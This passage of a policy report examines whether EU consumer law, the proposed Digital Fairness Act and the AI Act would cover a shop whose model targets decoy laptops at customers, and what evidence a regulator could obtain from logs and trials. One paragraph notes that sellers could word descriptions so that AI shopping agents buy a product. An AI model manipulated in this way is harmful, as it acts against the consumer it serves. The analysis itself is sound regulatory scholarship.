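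The reference to a group could matter a lot. Suppose D raises B's share from 30% to 33% among all the shop's customers, but from 30% to 45% among those the model selects. The shop could call a 3-point increase trivial, but would find it hard to say the same of 15 points. The more accurately a company finds the people who respond to a decoy, the easier it is to show that the decoy distorts the behaviour of the average person who sees it. But a court would first have to accept that people selected by a model, who may have nothing else in common, form a group in the legal sense.

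The shop could reply that a reasonably careful customer would compare A with B and ignore D. In a 2024 judgment about the Italian lender Compass Banca, which offered unrelated insurance with its loans, the EU's Court of Justice held that the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, but that cognitive biases may still impair her decisions. It also held that offering the two products together is not always unfair. A regulator can therefore rely on evidence of bias, but has to show that this particular use of the bias was unfair.

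A breach of professional diligence is the harder part to prove. Shopkeepers have long placed goods to make others beside them look attractive, and few people consider this dishonest. Predicting which customer the placement will sway is new. Before the Commission published its proposal, the DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) called for the law to state explicitly that exploiting "digital asymmetry or digital vulnerability" breaches the standard of diligence. Under such a rule, the shop would have had difficulty defending its model. The general standard in the proposal, as Legal 500 summarises it, still refers to honest market practice and good faith.

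### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (COM(2026) 1100), which would apply directly in all member states. The proposal carries over the existing rules on misleading and aggressive practices and adds new ones for digital commerce. The Commission notes that legislators wrote the directive for a market that predated the data and attention economy. The proposal also covers ordinary shops, which is why Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) call its title a misnomer in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*.

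Article 10 matters most for the laptop page. It would prohibit traders from designing, organising or operating online interfaces in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or to otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Its wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but it would apply to every trader with an online interface. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, it would also close the gap left by the exception in Article 25, and any breach of the new digital chapter would count as unfair in itself. A regulator who proved that the laptop page breached Article 10 would therefore not also have to prove a lack of professional diligence.

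The shop could still argue that every ranking affects what people buy, even one that puts the best laptop first. The existing directive deals with this by defining material distortion as appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision. The regulator would therefore have to show that D made the customer's decision worse informed, and the shop would answer that D gave her one more true price to compare.

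### The blacklist

Article 10 also refers to a list of dark patterns, which are interface designs that deceive, pressure or steer users into decisions they would not otherwise make. Traders could never use the patterns on this list, whatever their effect on a particular customer. Mediafax's *Abonamente greu de anulat, reduceri false și notificări înșelătoare*, citing a draft that Euronews obtained, gives ten patterns:

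- making it disproportionately harder to cancel a subscription than to start one
- hiding prices or the conditions for automatic renewal
- falsely suggesting that there is no alternative
- making false or unqualified claims about a product's availability or popularity
- repeating warnings about limited stock during checkout
- preselecting extra products or quantities
- presenting a refusal as the wrong choice
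- repeatedly pressing people to change a choice they have made
- using confusing double negatives
- sending fake notifications that someone has contacted the user

Decoys are not among them, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *European Commission Proposes Major Reform Of Consumer Protection Law* (2026) does not include them in the patterns it describes from the published proposal. But small changes to the laptop page would bring it within the list.

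| What the shop does | Banned pattern |
|---|---|
| Shows D beside B, truthfully described | None |
| Lists D as available although it is sold out | False claim about availability |
| Invents a figure for how many people bought B | False claim about popularity |
| Asks the customer again and again, after she picks A, whether she would prefer B | Pressing her to change her choice |
| Adds B's extended warranty to her basket in advance | Preselected extra product |

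Most of the listed patterns involve a falsehood, an obstacle or repeated pressure that an inspector can recognise from the page, but a decoy looks like any other product. Article 10(3) would let the Commission add decoys to the list later without new legislation, though the ban would be difficult to draft. Banning companies from showing an inferior product beside a better one would make many ordinary result lists illegal, since Mo and colleagues found such pairs in more than half of the rows on JD.com, without any evidence that anyone had planned them. If the ban covered only decoys that a company had chosen for their effect, a regulator would have to prove why the company chose them, which is the kind of inquiry a blacklist is supposed to make unnecessary.

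Sibony and colleagues welcome the power to update the list but think it should cover unfair practices offline as well. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over the limits of the Commission's power, since only legislators may decide the essential elements of a law.

### Vulnerable customers, personalised recommendations and prices

When a practice mainly affects particularly vulnerable people, a court can assess it from their point of view. The directive lists mental or physical infirmity, age and credulity as sources of vulnerability. Article 5(3) of the proposal replaces infirmity with disability and adds misfortunes or other circumstances serious enough to impair a person's judgement.

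Sibony and colleagues count it as progress that vulnerability can now result from personal circumstances. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that vulnerability online depends on the situation, because money worries, exhaustion, distress or loneliness can change how people respond to commercial pressure. A bereavement might be grave enough for Article 5(3), but an ordinary tiring day probably wouldn't be, even if the shop's model had learned that customers respond to decoys late in the evening. Susceptibility to decoys isn't credulity either, since the laptop customer believes nothing false. In its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), BEUC, the association of European consumer organisations, had asked for a more general change that would define the average consumer in a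 way that treats everyone as potentially vulnerable online.

Article 12 restricts personalised advertising. Legal 500 reports that the proposal's introductory recitals count product rankings and recommendations based on profiling as advertising, so Article 12 could cover the placement of D. But it prohibits such advertising only when the trader uses sensitive data, such as data about the customer's health or religion, or knows with reasonable certainty that she is a minor. Online platforms that already have similar duties under the Digital Services Act are exempt. If the customer is an adult and the model uses only her past clicks on laptops, Article 12 would not stop the shop from placing D.

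According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 contains no such ban. The Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says that the proposal prohibits advertising based on vulnerabilities. The more detailed descriptions of Article 12, including those by Legal 500 and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, support the blog's reading. The broader ban would have covered the laptop page only if being easily swayed by comparisons counted as a vulnerability.

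Article 13 would prohibit personalised prices that are reasonably likely to harm customers whom the trader knows to be minors or vulnerable. It wouldn't apply to the laptop shop, which charges everyone the same. It might apply if the shop raised D's price to 760 euros for one customer whom it knew to be a minor or vulnerable, to make B look better. She was never meant to buy D, so the shop could argue that nobody paid the personalised price, but a regulator could argue that it led her to spend 200 euros more on B.

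Neither article would require a company to collect extra data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable. This protects privacy, but a shop that predicts how people respond to decoys without examining why they respond that way would seldom have the knowledge needed for the bans to apply.

### An off switch for addictive features

Article 17 concerns products that encourage compulsive or excessive use. Companies would have to let people switch off autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, notifications unrelated to their own activity, rewards or penalties that encourage frequent use, and simulated relationships that keep them talking to a chatbot. The laptop page has none of these features. The article is more relevant to novelty preference, because it would let people stop an endless feed even if its recommender always found something new.

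Most of the criticism concerns the default. Domínguez de Olazábal writes that the Commission considered having companies turn such features off for everyone, but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer's experience. In the public consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred that people opt in. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, which companies made so tiresome that people blamed the privacy rules. She also wants it made clear that a feature with an off switch can still be illegal under Article 10.

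Politicians have made similar objections. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, the Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak calls relying on opt-outs a "historic mistake". The Social Democrats in the European Parliament want non-personalised recommendations to be the default. If shops had the same default, the laptop customer would not see a decoy chosen for her, but she might still see one shown to every customer.

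The proposal also covers AI agents that shop on people's behalf. TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* reports that consumers would have clearer rights when using these agents. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal would protect such consumers well. One difficulty is that the test in consumer law is how a practice affects a human consumer. If a seller words a description so that an agent buys B, the customer may never see the page, and her own judgement has not been distorted. A regulator would have to treat the agent's decision as hers or rely on a rule written for agents.

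### Fines, timetable and the objections of business

The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for widespread infringements that affect the EU as a whole. In cases that national authorities handle together, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, enforcement by the Commission is the main reason for choosing a regulation, since the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly.

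The proposal is not yet law. Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), dated 4 December, notes that it must still go through the legislative procedure, where the European Parliament and the Council may amend it. The rules would apply 12 months after they enter into force. Shortly before the proposal was published, CMS Wistrand's *Inside The EU's Planned Digital Fairness Act* (2026) predicted that this would not happen before the end of 2028. Until then, the 2005 directive continues to apply.

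Businesses object mainly to another layer of rules. PYMNTS's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) summarises an argument that existing consumer, platform and data protection laws already partly cover many of the practices. This is true of the laptop page but not very reassuring, because the most relevant existing rule is a general clause, and a regulator would have to prove a breach case by case. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that existing law often prohibits deceptive designs, but says they spread anyway.

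The two sides also weigh costs differently. According to Mediafax, the Commission's impact assessment puts the benefit to consumers at 13.7 billion euros a year, including the value of time saved, and the recurring cost to companies at 678 million euros. These figures cover everything from hidden fees to subscription traps, so they are little help in estimating the cost of decoys.

### How the British regulator classed decoys

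The UK's Competition and Markets Authority does name decoys in its 2022 review of online choice architecture, the ways in which websites present choices. It sorted 21 practices into three groups, according to whether they concern the structure of the choice, the information people receive or the pressure on them. The first group includes defaults, ranking, and a single category for choice overload and decoys.

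This classification fits the laptop page better than the EU's blacklist does, because it doesn't require a false statement or pressure. But it doesn't make decoys illegal. The authority treated choice architecture as potentially helpful as well as harmful, and for evidence of harm it reviewed existing research instead of running its own trials of decoys. In that research, the evidence that decoys can shift choices is more reliable than the evidence that they leave shoppers worse off. A British regulator would therefore still have to prove that a particular decoy was unfair under general consumer law, much as a European one would.

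### What a regulator could prove

An outsider cannot tell why D is on the page. Franck and Peitz note that users often cannot observe whether a product is prominent because it is relevant, because someone paid, or because the platform favours its own goods. They describe an "inferential gap" between a recommender's design and the objective behind it, and list fifteen objectives that could lead it away from independent advice. A regulator therefore needs the company's internal records. Jones Day's *The European Commission Proposes An Offline And Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that under the proposal a judge or authority could require information about an online practice's design, operation and effect on consumers' behaviour.

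The model could show what the company was trying to do. A company that wants to target decoys would estimate something like this for each customer:

uplift(x) = P(buys B | x, D shown) − P(buys B | x, D not shown)

Here x is everything the shop knows about the customer. Marketers use similar estimates to decide who should get a discount, so the calculation alone proves little. But if the program showed D only when the uplift exceeded 0.10, that would be good evidence that the company chose D for its effect. If D were there because it might suit the customer, the program would decide whether to show it based on how likely she was to want it, not on how far it would push her towards B.

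A large neural network or a bandit algorithm may contain no such rule. The regulator could then use the logs to compare customers with the same apparent interest in D. If the system shows D to 80% of those who are easily swayed by comparisons and 10% of the others, D's relevance doesn't explain the difference. This is evidence of how the system behaves, but not that anyone intended it. Intent may not be decisive, because Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act covers systems that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, and Article 10 of the proposal concerns an interface's likely effects.

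Logs are weaker evidence of whether D changed what people bought, because the customers who saw it may have been inclined towards expensive laptops anyway. Randomised trials, which many companies run routinely, avoid this problem. Suppose the shop took 2,000 of the customers its model had selected, and showed a random 1,000 the list without D and the other 1,000 the list with D. If 300 people in the first group and 450 in the second bought B, the gap would be about seven times its standard error, so it would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

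That result would be strong evidence for a regulator, who has to show the effect on an average member of the group, but it would help an individual customer much less. If the decoy D deterred nobody from buying B, about 150 of the 450 buyers chose B because of D, and the other 300 would have bought it anyway. Any one buyer could therefore show only a one-in-three chance that the decoy had changed her decision.

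The trial also doesn't establish harm. Assuming the 150 extra buyers would otherwise have bought A, they spent 30,000 euros more in total, but they also got better laptops. To meet the AI Act's threshold, a regulator would need evidence such as returns, complaints or unpaid bills. Proving that the buyers' decisions were less informed, as consumer law requires, would be easier. The regulator could repeat the trial with a sentence stating that B costs 200 euros more than A for six extra hours. If D then stopped affecting sales, this would suggest that the original page hadn't made that comparison clear.

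A company could avoid creating such evidence by never measuring the effect of its decoys. An order to disclose records would then produce nothing useful on the main question. BEUC asked for a rule requiring businesses to prove that they comply once consumers signal possible misconduct. That rule would give the shop a reason to run the trial itself, because without one it would find it hard to show that D was harmless.
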